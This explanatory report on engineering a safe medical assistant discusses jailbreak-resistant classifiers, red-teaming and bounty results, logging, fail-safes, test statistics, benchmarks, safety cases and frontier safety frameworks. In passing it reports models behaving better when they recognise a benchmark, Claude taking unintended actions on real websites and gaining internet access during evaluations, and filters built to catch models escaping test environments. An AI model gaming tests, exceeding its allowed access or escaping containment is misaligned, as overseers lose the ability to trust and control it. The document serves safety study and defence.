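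In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a written list of permitted and restricted content. They call this list a constitution, but it is separate from the document that describes how Claude should behave. For example, the model may list common medicines but may not explain how to purify restricted chemicals. The researchers had a language model write questions and answers in each category, then varied them by translating and rephrasing. They used these to train one filter that checks questions and another that checks answers as the model writes them, so the system can stop an answer partway through.

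Researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets past the safeguards on most questions in a field. After an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attempts, nobody had got the prototype to answer all ten test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be suitable for everyday use, so the researchers built a more practical version.

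Attackers later found ways to make a question and its answer each look harmless when checked separately. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore had the filter judge each answer together with its question. They also reduced the computing required by screening every conversation with a "probe", a simple calculation on the model's own internal activity. The probe needs almost no extra computing because the model has already produced that activity. It sends about 5.5 per cent of conversations to a larger filter, and the system then combines the probe's and the filter's scores.

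| | Practical version, 2025 | Successor, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | Refused over 95% of attacks in an automated test, against 14% without filters | Attackers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts |
| Refusals in ordinary use | 0.38 percentage points more than without filters | 0.05% of requests |
| Computing cost | 23.7% on top of the model's own | 3.5% of the cost of the older filters |

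The clearest improvement is that the new filters use less computing power. If the older filters added about a quarter to the computing power needed to run a model, the new ones would add about 1 per cent.

When Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the older design, it refused only 0.073 per cent of ordinary requests, so the new design explains little of the drop in refusals from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent.

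The evidence for better protection is also limited. Attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the older design. At that rate, they would have found between three and four in 198,000 attempts on the new one. Even at that rate, they would have found one or none about 12 per cent of the time, assuming each attempt had an equal and independent chance of success.

The clinic can't use these filters to catch wrong doses, because Anthropic designed them to catch content about weapons. But it could train its own in the same way, or adapt an openly shared filter model. Pharmacists could restrict answers that state a dose before the assistant knows who will take it, and permit urgent advice after an overdose. Without examples of permitted answers, the filter would refuse too much. The clinic could add a probe only if it ran the model itself or the supplier offered one.

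The clinic should also expect more false alarms than Anthropic reported, because its patients' harmless questions are often about the same subjects as the dangerous ones. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate filters did. The clinic should check each whole answer before displaying any of it, because if the filter stops an answer halfway through, the patient might see the single dose but not the daily maximum.

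### How much a filter adds

Suppose the clinic's model errs in 5 per cent of the 100 hazardous conversations, so that without a filter it gives five harmful answers a month. With a filter, the number that reach patients is

$$H = N \times e \times m,$$

where $N$ is the number of hazardous conversations, $e$ is the model's error rate and $m$ is the share of its errors that the filter misses. If the filter catches 90 per cent of harmful answers, whatever caused them, then

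$$H = 100 \times 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.5.$$

This meets the clinic's requirement of fewer than one harmful answer a month, though it still means six a year.

The calculation assumes that the filter's mistakes are independent of the model's, which is often untrue. For example, if nobody mentions that a painkiller is for a child, the filter will not flag the model's adult dose. If the filter misses half of the model's errors for reasons like this, 2.5 harmful answers a month get through and the system fails the requirement. A filter can catch 90 per cent of the wrong answers in a general test and still miss half of the errors a particular model makes. The clinic should therefore test the filter on wrong answers from its own assistant.

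Adding another filter of the same kind may not help much. *Designing Secure AI-based Systems* (Schneider, Saha and colleagues, 2024) collects 16 design guidelines. One recommends running identical AI components in parallel, and another recommends running different ones. Identical copies help if one breaks down, but they have the same blind spots. Cunningham and colleagues found that two separate filters' scores were more closely correlated with each other than the probe's scores were with a separate filter's. Pairing the probe with a separate filter also stopped more attacks than pairing the two separate filters.

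Even a very different filter can't detect that a medicine is for a child if nobody has mentioned a child. The clinic could instead make patients say who will take a medicine before the assistant answers any question about a dose. This adds one tap and could prevent most of the errors the filter misses.

Filters also block harmless answers. If this one blocks 1 per cent of them, patients lose about 1,000 harmless answers a month. It catches at most 4.5 harmful answers in the same period, so fewer than one in 200 blocked answers is harmful. If the clinic sends every blocked question to a pharmacist, patients still get an answer, and the pharmacists have about 33 extra questions a day. At a false-block rate of 0.05 per cent, they would have fewer than two a day.

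### Logs

The clinic has to keep a record to find the harmful answers that get through. Schneider and colleagues recommend a recorder like an aircraft's black box to capture what the AI produced and what else was happening in the system. For each conversation, the clinic should log the documents the assistant read, the actions it requested, the filter's decision and the name of anyone who confirmed an action. The log will contain health information, so it needs access controls as strict as those on the patients' records.

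A pharmacist who reads a random sample of the log would find very few harmful answers. If 2.5 of the 100,000 conversations each month contain one, a pharmacist who reads 500 a month should expect to find one about every 80 months. It would be better to start with conversations in which the filter came close to blocking the answer, or in which the patient later phoned about the same medicine. The pharmacist should still read a few conversations that nothing has flagged, because some harmful answers will not come close to triggering the filter.

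The four incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations show how hard it is to search logs well. The company first scanned about 141,000 records and found three incidents, but the search missed a set of evaluations that also had internet access. It did not find the fourth incident, which happened in January, until August. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. A scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The logs let Anthropic find the January incident afterwards, but they did not stop it.

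### Failing to a safe state

A system that detects a problem as it happens has to stop without causing another. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a filter that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. The filter blocks the attempted action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

The clinic's assistant can't always just end the task, because a patient may need help urgently. If the filter stops working, the assistant should stop writing answers about medicines and instead show the approved leaflets, the pharmacist's phone number and emergency instructions. If the records system is down, the assistant should tell patients that it hasn't requested their prescription, so they don't wait for medicine nobody is preparing.

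Schneider and colleagues also recommend a switch that changes a system from acting on its own to making suggestions for a person to review. If the clinic discovers a fault in how the assistant books appointments, it could use the switch to have receptionists approve each booking while engineers repair the fault. The assistant would be slower, but patients could still use it.

These fallbacks need testing too. When people attacked Anthropic's prototype classifiers, one of them appeared to have found a universal jailbreak because an error in the surrounding software let the model send up to 128 more tokens after the filter had detected the harmful content. The clinic's team should switch off the filter in a test system, ask about a child's dose, and check that no answer from the model appears on the screen.

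## Testing the system and deciding on release

The clinic network now has an assistant with limited permissions, filters and a fallback for when they fail. Before patients use the assistant, the network has to find out, using more than one kind of test, whether under 1 per cent of hazardous conversations end in a harmful answer.

### Which tests to run, and in what order

Benchmarks are the cheapest place to start, because they put the same questions to every model and the network can use published scores to shortlist models before paying for one. For example, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index of how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. A clinic needs both, because a model that won't discuss overdoses is dangerous too. But no public benchmark includes the clinic's leaflets, filter or patients.

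Expert review can begin once there is a working version. Pharmacists read the assistant's answers to common questions, look for errors a layperson would not recognise, and agree on how to apply the definition of "harmful". *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar review, in which psychiatric specialists at Stanford marked chatbots' answers about suicide and self-harm because an ordinary reviewer may miss some unacceptable ones.

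Red-teaming, the deliberate search for failures, shows that a failure is possible and how it happens, but gives little idea of how often ordinary patients will encounter it, because attackers adapt. In an early study that Ghosh and colleagues report, the company PRISM Eval raised the success rate of its attack prompts from 8 to 78 per cent in fewer than five rounds of automated improvement. Published rates for single attempts can also understate the risk from repeated attempts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra will succeed at 1.4 per cent. At that rate, an attacker who made 50 independent attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

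After red-teaming, the team fixes what it can and then stops changing the system. The team should wait until then to measure the rate of harmful answers on questions it has not used before, because an earlier measurement would not describe the final system.

A field trial with a small share of real patients comes last. It can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test, such as patients pasting in a photograph of a packet. But it is a poor way to measure a rare failure. A trial with 5 per cent of patients would include about five hazardous conversations a month, so the network would need five years to collect 300.

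### How many tests the 1 per cent requirement needs

Let $p$ be the true share of hazardous conversations that end in a harmful answer. If the network runs $n$ independent test conversations, the chance that none of them fails is $(1-p)^n$. The network wants that chance to be at most 5 per cent if the assistant is really at the 1 per cent limit or worse, so it needs

$$(1-0.01)^n \le 0.05, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1.$$

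If the system gives no harmful answers in 299 hazardous conversations, the test supports the requirement at 95 per cent confidence. By the same formula, a limit of 0.1 per cent requires 2,995 such conversations.

The network may prefer a test that allows a failure or two. To allow up to $k$ failures, it needs the smallest $n$ for which

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,p^i(1-p)^{n-i} \le 0.05.$$

With $p$ at 1 per cent, allowing one failure takes 473 conversations. The table also gives the chance that a good assistant passes.

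| Failures allowed | Conversations needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |

With a filter that catches 90 per cent of harmful answers, the clinic's assistant would have a rate of about 0.5 per cent. That meets the requirement, but the third column shows that the assistant would still fail the shortest test almost four times out of five. The network has to either build an assistant several times better than the limit or pay for a much longer test that allows more failures.

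The team also has to choose a row before it starts. If it runs 299 conversations and extends the test to 473 only if it sees one failure, an assistant that fails in exactly 1 per cent of conversations has a 7.6 per cent chance of passing at either stage, instead of 5 per cent. If the team fixes the fault behind a failure, it can't rerun the same conversations as a test, because it has now adjusted the assistant to them.

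All of this assumes that the graders recognise every harmful answer. If they miss one in five, the network needs 373 clean conversations instead of 299. It could have two pharmacists grade each conversation separately, which should reduce the number they miss.

### Whose questions to ask

The formula also assumes that the test conversations are a random sample of the hazardous conversations patients will have. A developer who writes 299 of them knows what the test is for, and so will probably spell the drugs correctly, use their generic names and mention the child in the first line. A worried parent who does not know which details matter may not do any of this.

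Conversations written by the same few people also tend to be similar. If the 299 are variations on 30 questions, and the variations pass or fail together, the network has only 30 independent tests. Thirty passes with no failures support an upper limit of about 9.5 per cent on the failure rate. Anthropic used more than 200 prompts, each in three variations, to check whether Claude searches the web when someone asks about the US midterm elections. Varying the wording is sensible, but those 600 or so tests may provide little more statistical evidence than 200 would.

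Users' requests can also differ from the ones that worry testers. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51 per cent of US conversations were about elections or voting, but only about 0.01 per cent asked Claude whom or what to vote for. A test of voting recommendations alone would therefore cover roughly one election conversation in 50.

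The clinic's phone calls and messages from last year are a better source of questions. Staff can remove the names, have pharmacists mark the hazardous conversations, and pick from those at random, keeping the patients' wording and spelling.

### Testing the system that people will use

A test run before the November 2026 US midterms shows that results can depend on which AI system is tested. Innovating for the Public Good, a US non-profit, commissioned the test of seven chatbots and AI search tools. The researchers used questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions, word for word. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that 13.9 per cent of October's answers about how to vote were inaccurate or out of date. Only 5.9 per cent could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude gave a wrong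 or outdated answer one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four, and ChatGPT one in ten.

A model's training data stops at some date, so it doesn't include a deadline that a state set later. Anthropic explains that Claude can find up-to-date information if it can search the web. The same model could therefore give the correct deadline in a product with web search but an outdated one in a product without it.

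States United's *AI and Elections* tested AI tools under different user set-ups. Testers used ChatGPT through a free account, and Google's AI both in a private browsing session and through an account with a history of election-sceptic browsing. In every set-up, the tools were inconsistent about directing voters to their state's official election website.

Results also differed by language. Gardner reports that 32 per cent of questions about voting asked in Spanish got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14 per cent of the same questions in English.

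The clinic should therefore run its test conversations through the patients' own web page, signed in as test patients, with the real leaflets, forms and filter in place. If many patients write in a second language, that language needs its own sample, because the average could be good even if the rate in a small group is bad. A supplier's figures for the model alone are useful for shortlisting, but they don't count towards the 299.

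### What safety benchmarks measure

Even if the network uses safety scores only for shortlisting, it needs to know what they measure. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) found that scores on many safety benchmarks were closely correlated with models' general ability. A developer could therefore present an ordinary improvement in ability as progress on safety.

A model can also seem safe because it lacks ability. In a pilot that Ghosh and colleagues describe, testers paired pictures with short questions, such as a bottle of bleach with "Should I drink this?" Some openly available models seemed safe only because they had misunderstood the question.

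#### AILuminate

Ghosh and colleagues introduced AILuminate, one of the more careful attempts at a common standard. MLCommons runs the benchmark and is a non-profit whose board includes academics and companies. AILuminate tests chatbots in 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm and privacy. For each language, MLCommons publishes 12,000 prompts for practice and keeps another 12,000 private for the official test, so that developers cannot train on them.

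Several language models judge whether each answer breaks the benchmark's rules, and people check a small share of the judgements. MLCommons keeps the method of combining the models' verdicts secret, to make it harder to game. It then divides the system's percentage of violating answers by that of a reference system:

$$S^* = \frac{S_{\text{system}}}{S_{\text{reference}}}.$$

The reference is the rate of violating answers from the worse-scoring of the two best small open models. A system with half that rate or less earns "Very Good", and one with three times the rate or more earns "Poor". Only "Excellent" has a fixed limit, of 0.1 per cent. If the reference rate were 4 per cent, a system at 2 per cent would earn "Very Good", even though the clinic allows only 1 per cent.

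A larger problem for the clinic is that AILuminate does not test whether medical advice is accurate, although one of its categories covers specialist advice, including health. Each test is also a single question and answer, so it cannot catch an assistant that gives in when a patient insists. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the judging models make enough errors that a system's true grade could plausibly be any of several.

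By June 2026, MLCommons had published results in English and French, and no system had reached "Excellent". On its draft jailbreak benchmark, *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, three anonymous systems earned "Very Good" and none did better. MLCommons warned that the draft's error rates made it unsuitable for high-stakes decisions. It planned a full version for early 2026, but its website still listed the draft in June. A separate group is developing a standard for agents, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*.

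#### Whether benchmarks agree

Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, tested how much a benchmark's score depends on how it grades answers. They split each of five safety benchmarks into its questions and its scorer, meaning the judging model and its instructions. They then used every scorer to grade 13 open models' answers to every set of questions.

The ForbiddenQuestions benchmark's own scorer rated 97 per cent of the answers unsafe, while the other four scorers rated between about 12 and 45 per cent of answers to the same questions unsafe. Across the study, changing the scorer generally affected the results more than changing the questions did, though Khan and Hadfield-Menell treat this as suggestive because the sample was small.

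The safest and least safe models kept roughly the same rank whichever combination the researchers used. The models in the middle moved much more, especially those fine-tuned for a particular field. Meditron3, a medical model, moved across six places in a ranking of 13. A clinic comparing specialist models is therefore using benchmarks where they are least dependable. The benchmarks also ranked models similarly on some harms, such as fraud, but not on others, such as privacy, which matters at least as much to a clinic.

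Reviews of the wider field suggest these faults are common. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 68 per cent of the safety benchmarks it examined used single exchanges, and only 38 per cent tied their definitions to an established framework, regulation or social standard. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 articles on AI benchmarks, of which 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) adds that public benchmarks lose value as their questions leak into training data or become too easy.

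*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found considerable overlap between benchmarks. Across eight benchmarks and 192 models, three factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly they refuse, how truthful they are, and how they handle harm that depends on context. A model's good scores on five benchmarks may therefore all reflect the same quality. The overlap is compatible with the disagreements that Khan and Hadfield-Menell found, because benchmarks can share a few broad factors and still rank similar models differently.

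Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also found that about ten well-chosen questions can reproduce the full score on several benchmarks. That could save developers a lot of money when they compare models, but it does not shorten the clinic's test, because ten answers without a failure are too few to show that a model's failure rate is under 1 per cent.

#### When a model recognises a test

These results may also differ from real use because models can often detect that they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick and tentative experiment in which Anthropic's model took a forbidden shortcut in 34 per cent of attempts at one task. The figure fell to 7 per cent when an opening line identified the task as part of a benchmark.

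Models can also look less safe in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' safety decisions in tests and in similar real work at OpenAI, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. The clinic can reduce the problem by using real patients' wording in its tests, and by comparing the results with the logs once patients are using the assistant.

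### A safety case for the assistant

After testing, someone at the network has to decide whether the results are good enough. A safety case sets out the reasons for that decision. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as an organised argument, backed by evidence, for why the risk from a system is acceptable in a particular setting. The developer starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe and has to argue otherwise. Test results alone are not a safety case, because the developer also has to explain why they are enough.

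Suppose the clinic's team chose the test with 473 conversations and found one harmful answer. Its safety case for advice about medicines could be quite short:

- **Claim:** When patients use the present version on the clinic's website in English, under 1 per cent of hazardous conversations result in a harmful answer reaching them.
- **Argument:** Patients have to say who will take a medicine before they can ask about a dose, which removes the most common cause of wrong doses. A filter checks each answer before it appears. The test measured what still got through both.
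- **Evidence:** The 473 conversations came at random from last year's records, and two pharmacists graded each one. The team also has the red-teaming reports, and a test showing that patients get the approved leaflets when the filter stops working.
- **Strongest doubt:** The records come from conversations with pharmacists, who ask good questions. Patients may tell the assistant less, in which case the real conversations will be harder than the test.

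Writing down the doubt helps the network decide what to do next. The team could rerun part of the test using only each patient's opening message. When real patients start using the assistant, the team should look first for missing details. Someone who didn't build the assistant should review the case, since the team that wrote it has reasons to want the answer to be yes.

### What developers have learned from safety cases

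Buhl and colleagues proposed safety cases for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, partly because nuclear power, aviation and other industries already used them. As an example, they capped the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people at one in ten million a year. No developer could test this by sampling as the clinic does, because supporting the claim at 95 per cent confidence would take about 30 million years of operation without such an event.

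Their sketch therefore argues that the model is not capable enough to cause such harm, and uses tests of dangerous abilities as evidence. This argument stops working as models improve, and by 2025 several companies could no longer make it for biological weapons. They have to argue instead that their safeguards are good enough, which is harder to show because attackers adapt.

The use of safety cases for AI has spread since 2024. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks, and the UK AI Security Institute has built sketches and templates. But *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that this work uses the name while omitting much of the method. In established industries, engineers begin a safety case when they start designing a system and update it until the system is retired, whereas most of the work on frontier AI concentrates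 on the decision to release a finished model. The paper draws a comparison with aircraft, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not just because they don't crash in tests.

Feakins and colleagues also found faults in the arguments. In one published example, the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough. Safety engineers call this danger "paper safety", where people use a document to justify a decision they have already made. Feakins and colleagues do not claim that anyone intended this in the existing work, and they consider its testing methods rigorous.

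Their criticism seems right, except that part of any case for a frontier model has to come late, because some abilities come to light only after training. But developers can record much of it earlier, such as what they removed from the training data and why they expected that to help. For the clinic, the strongest evidence that the assistant cannot change a dose is that developers decided at the design stage to give it no means of doing so. A case that began with the test results would probably leave out that decision.

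Whether safety cases prevent accidents is still uncertain. Buhl and colleagues acknowledged that there was little empirical evidence that safety cases work, and that critics in other industries thought they gave false assurance, although most practitioners considered them effective.

### Releasing in stages and deciding when to withdraw

The clinic can limit the damage from a mistaken safety case by starting small. At first, the assistant could draft answers about medicines for 5 per cent of patients, and a pharmacist could read every draft before it goes out. That is about 1,000 conversations a month, or 33 a day. The pharmacists will quickly see whether patients leave out details that callers used to give. In the next stage, the assistant answers the same share of patients directly, and a pharmacist reads the logs the same day. The assistant can then serve a quarter of patients, and finally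 everyone.

Before each stage, the network should write down the conditions for moving on and for stopping. Once the assistant is running, people will argue about the drawbacks of every option, and it is easy to explain away bad answers one at a time. Some of the conditions can be judged without statistics. For example, if a patient suffers a serious injury that the assistant may have caused, or the filter stops working, the network switches off answers about medicines the same day and directs patients back to the approved leaflets.

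For less serious harm, the network could set a monthly threshold. Suppose that, with all patients using the assistant, it withdraws the answers if staff find three or more harmful ones in a month. If the true rate of harmful answers is 0.5 per cent, the count would reach three by chance in only 1.4 per cent of months, or about once in six years. If something breaks and the rate rises to 5 per cent, there is an 88 per cent chance of reaching the threshold within a month. But if staff find only half of the harmful answers, that chance falls to about 46 per cent. A low count is therefore reassuring only if the network knows how many harmful answers its staff would miss. It can estimate this by adding some known bad answers to those that pharmacists review.

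The assistant should also be retested whenever the model changes, because the safety case covers only the current version. A supplier may not announce every change. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that their statistical method could detect when a provider had changed the model behind an interface, so the network could ask the assistant a small fixed set of questions every week and investigate if the pattern of answers shifts.

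Before restarting the system after a withdrawal, the team should have to find the cause, fix it and pass the full test again on new conversations. The network should set this condition before launch too, because a quicker test will be tempting when patients are queuing on the phone.

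## Organising a developer so that safety work counts

The clinic network plans to stop its assistant from answering questions about medicines if staff find three or more harmful answers in a month. The plan protects patients only if someone counts the harmful answers and is free to act on the count, even when the phone lines are full. The company that trained the model has the same problem, with more people involved and more money at stake in each release.

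### Who owns a hazard, and who can stop a release

Each hazard needs an owner, one named person who knows how well the safeguards are working and can change them. For wrong advice about medicines, the owner should probably be whoever runs the assistant, because that person controls its instructions, its filter and the form that asks who will take a medicine. A safety specialist who owned the hazard but controlled none of these could only ask others to make changes.

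The person who runs a product usually has a launch date to meet, so someone else should have the power to stop a release. The network could give this power to its chief pharmacist, and let any pharmacist on duty switch off answers about medicines. It should be easy to stop the system and hard to restart it, because a false alarm means that patients spend an evening reading approved leaflets, while a missed problem could kill somebody. The pharmacists should also practise using the switch, so that they find any obstacles before an emergency, such as a password that only an off-duty engineer has.

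In a large company, a safety officer can stop a release only if the people above allow it. At Anthropic, a group of trustees called the Long-Term Benefit Trust helps choose the board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's share-sale documents that the founders will largely run it indefinitely through a special share, and that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. Outsiders therefore have to rely on the founders' judgement more than the trust's existence might suggest.

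### Review, concerns, incidents and rewards

The person who reviews the safety case should gain nothing from the launch. They should also read the test conversations in full, because a summary written by the product team tends to leave out what the team has stopped noticing.

Staff also need a way to raise concerns without going through their own manager. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to build a "healthy risk culture". According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, the code's examples include leaders who set the tone, enough independence for staff to assess risks without bias, and internal reporting channels that people use and managers answer. A company can check whether its channels are used and answered by counting the concerns and timing the replies. If thousands of employees raise none in a year, the most likely explanation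 is that they don't trust the channel.

Incident records should include near misses, where something went wrong but nobody was hurt. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) points out that existing incident databases mostly cover harm that has already happened. If the filter catches 90 per cent of the harmful answers from the clinic's model, there are nine near misses for every harmful answer that reaches a patient. The team can learn from those nine before anyone is injured, though it will learn little from them about the kinds of error that the filter misses.

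Developers have to start keeping records before they know what they are looking for. The EU code's drafters warn that the information leading up to a serious incident is often scattered, and may have been lost or overwritten by the time anyone notices the incident. Noticing can take a long time. Anthropic discovered Claude's unintended actions on real websites only in a later review. Its August 2026 risk report also disclosed that one of its classifiers for chemical and biological risks had had a gap for eleven months, according to a security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

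Rewards can undermine safety work if they discourage staff from finding problems. Suppose one clinic's assistant gives two harmful answers a month and the staff find both, while another's gives five and the staff find one. A bonus for reporting the fewest harmful answers would go to the second clinic. It would be better to reward staff for finding a larger share of the bad answers that the network plants in the logs, and to make sure that nobody loses a promotion for delaying a launch.

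### Ten people or several thousand

The software firm that adapts the clinic's model might employ ten people. It has to make the same decisions as a company that builds frontier models, but it can't copy that company's departments. The table lists an arrangement that could work for each.

| Decision | Ten-person firm | Frontier laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns a hazard | The engineer who built that part, with the founder as deputy | A named manager with a budget and a deputy |
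| Who can stop a release | Any employee, and the client under the contract | A senior officer outside the product teams; the board hears of any override |
| Who reviews | The client's pharmacists, or another small firm in exchange | A team that doesn't report to product managers, and outside evaluators |
| How staff raise concerns | With the founder, or with the client if the founder is the problem | Through an anonymous channel with a route to the board |
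| How incidents are recorded | In one file that everyone reads each week | In a searchable database, with analysts who look for patterns |
| What earns a reward | Finding faults, with time set aside to do it | The same, written into the criteria for promotion |

The small firm's main weakness is a lack of independence. The founder who decides whether the assistant is ready also needs the clinic's payment to cover next month's wages. The clinic can compensate for this by agreeing in the contract to pay separately for the safety test, whether or not the assistant passes. The laboratory can afford independent reviewers, but what one employee knows may never reach the person who decides, and adding another committee can make this worse.

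### What management standards ask for

Two documents give developers a ready-made structure. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, and organisations can use it voluntarily. It divides the work into four functions:

- **Govern:** assign responsibilities and set policies.
- **Map:** work out what the system is for and whom it could harm.
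- **Measure:** test and track the risks.
- **Manage:** decide which risks to deal with first, and act.

The clinic has already done much of this. Its hazard analysis counts as mapping, its 473 test conversations as measurement, and its rule for withdrawing the assistant as management.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies and routines an organisation uses to control its work on AI. The organisation has to assign roles, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct any problems found. Unlike with the NIST framework, an organisation can have an outside body audit its management system and certify that it meets the standard.

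The certificate shows that the organisation has a system for making decisions about AI and that auditors found it in use, but not that any product is safe. While following its system correctly, a certified firm could assess and record the risk of wrong doses, have a manager accept a rate of 5 per cent, and review that decision every year. A certificate may also cover only part of a company. The clinic should treat it as a sign that the firm will be able to answer questions about safety, and then ask for the results of the 473 conversations.

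### Frontier safety frameworks

Neither standard specifies what a developer should do when a model becomes capable of something dangerous. Frontier safety frameworks try to fill this gap. The developer names a capability threshold in advance, such as the ability to give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, and commits to particular safeguards for any model that reaches it. Deciding beforehand makes it harder to argue later that a finished, expensive model doesn't need the safeguards.

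The EU code's safety chapter, published on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, describes what a complete framework contains. Developers must define tiers of risk, justify which risks they consider acceptable, and describe the safeguards each tier would require. They must also state who is responsible for each process and when lighter tests will take place during development. For each risk with tiers, they must estimate when one of their models will pass the highest tier reached so far. This estimate is useful because safeguards take time to build. If a company needs six months to secure its model's weights against theft but expects to reach the relevant tier in four, the safeguard will be two months late even if work starts now.

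The frameworks differ most in what happens if the safeguards are not ready. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's policy used to include a commitment to pause. The company dropped that commitment in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026, which it describes as a voluntary framework (Anthropic, 2026). Semafor, quoting TIME, reports one executive's reason, which was that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

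Anthropic's policy now separates what the company plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. This is partly reasonable, because a pause by one company may achieve little if a less careful one takes the lead. But every competitor can make the same argument, and a stopping rule does not bind a company that can replace it when it becomes expensive.

### How Anthropic met its own threshold

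One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. If models improve much faster, a company has less time to test each one, and the people in charge may lose track of what is happening inside it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, sets out the definition. The company meets the threshold if it observes or expects its models to improve twice as fast as they would without much help from AI, with automation plausibly accounting for a substantial part of the increase. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. (A model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost would meet the threshold by another route.)

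In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of 2. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, and that Anthropic added that the overall speed-up could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the report's own indicators, and thought the public version understated the acceleration. "Less than 2" was accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean a much lower figure, such as 1.3.

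In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. It also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. METR had earlier objected, in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* on the February risk report, that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration short of full automation.

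METR then studied Anthropic's progress up to October. Most of the team judged that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the increase. However, a speed-up of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The benchmark analysis gave a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the study, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the published findings showed Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

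Anthropic announced in a securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold. Zinner reports that the company based this on its expectations for future models and its general pace of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, it had published its assessment that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The statements are compatible because the assessment concerns a single model and the filing concerns the company's direction.

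The filing also shows why it helps to take expectations into account. On 2 November, Anthropic had added an admission that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. Benchmark trends reveal a faster pace only once the research behind it is finished. But outsiders can't check the forecast. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

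A threshold of 2 is also hard to use when the measurement is this imprecise. If an estimate could be a third too low, a true value of 2 might be measured as 1.33, so a company that wants its safeguards in place by 2 should start adding them when the estimate reaches about 1.3. The clinic can likewise investigate after two harmful answers in a month instead of waiting for a third.

Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. Its plans at this stage include recording critical development work and using AI to look for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and risk reports with outside review. The company said in November that it was still evaluating the implications.

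### What is binding in December 2026

Some of what developers do about safety is now a legal duty, but much of it is still a promise.

| Measure | Status | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act duties for the most advanced general-purpose models | Binding since 2 August 2025 | Assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents |
| Safety chapter of the EU code of practice | Voluntary | A detailed way to comply with those duties |
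| California's SB 53 | Binding since 1 January 2026 | Publishing and following a safety framework, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary | Internal controls, audits and board oversight |
| Three proposals in Congress | Not law | A federal regulator that could block dangerous models |

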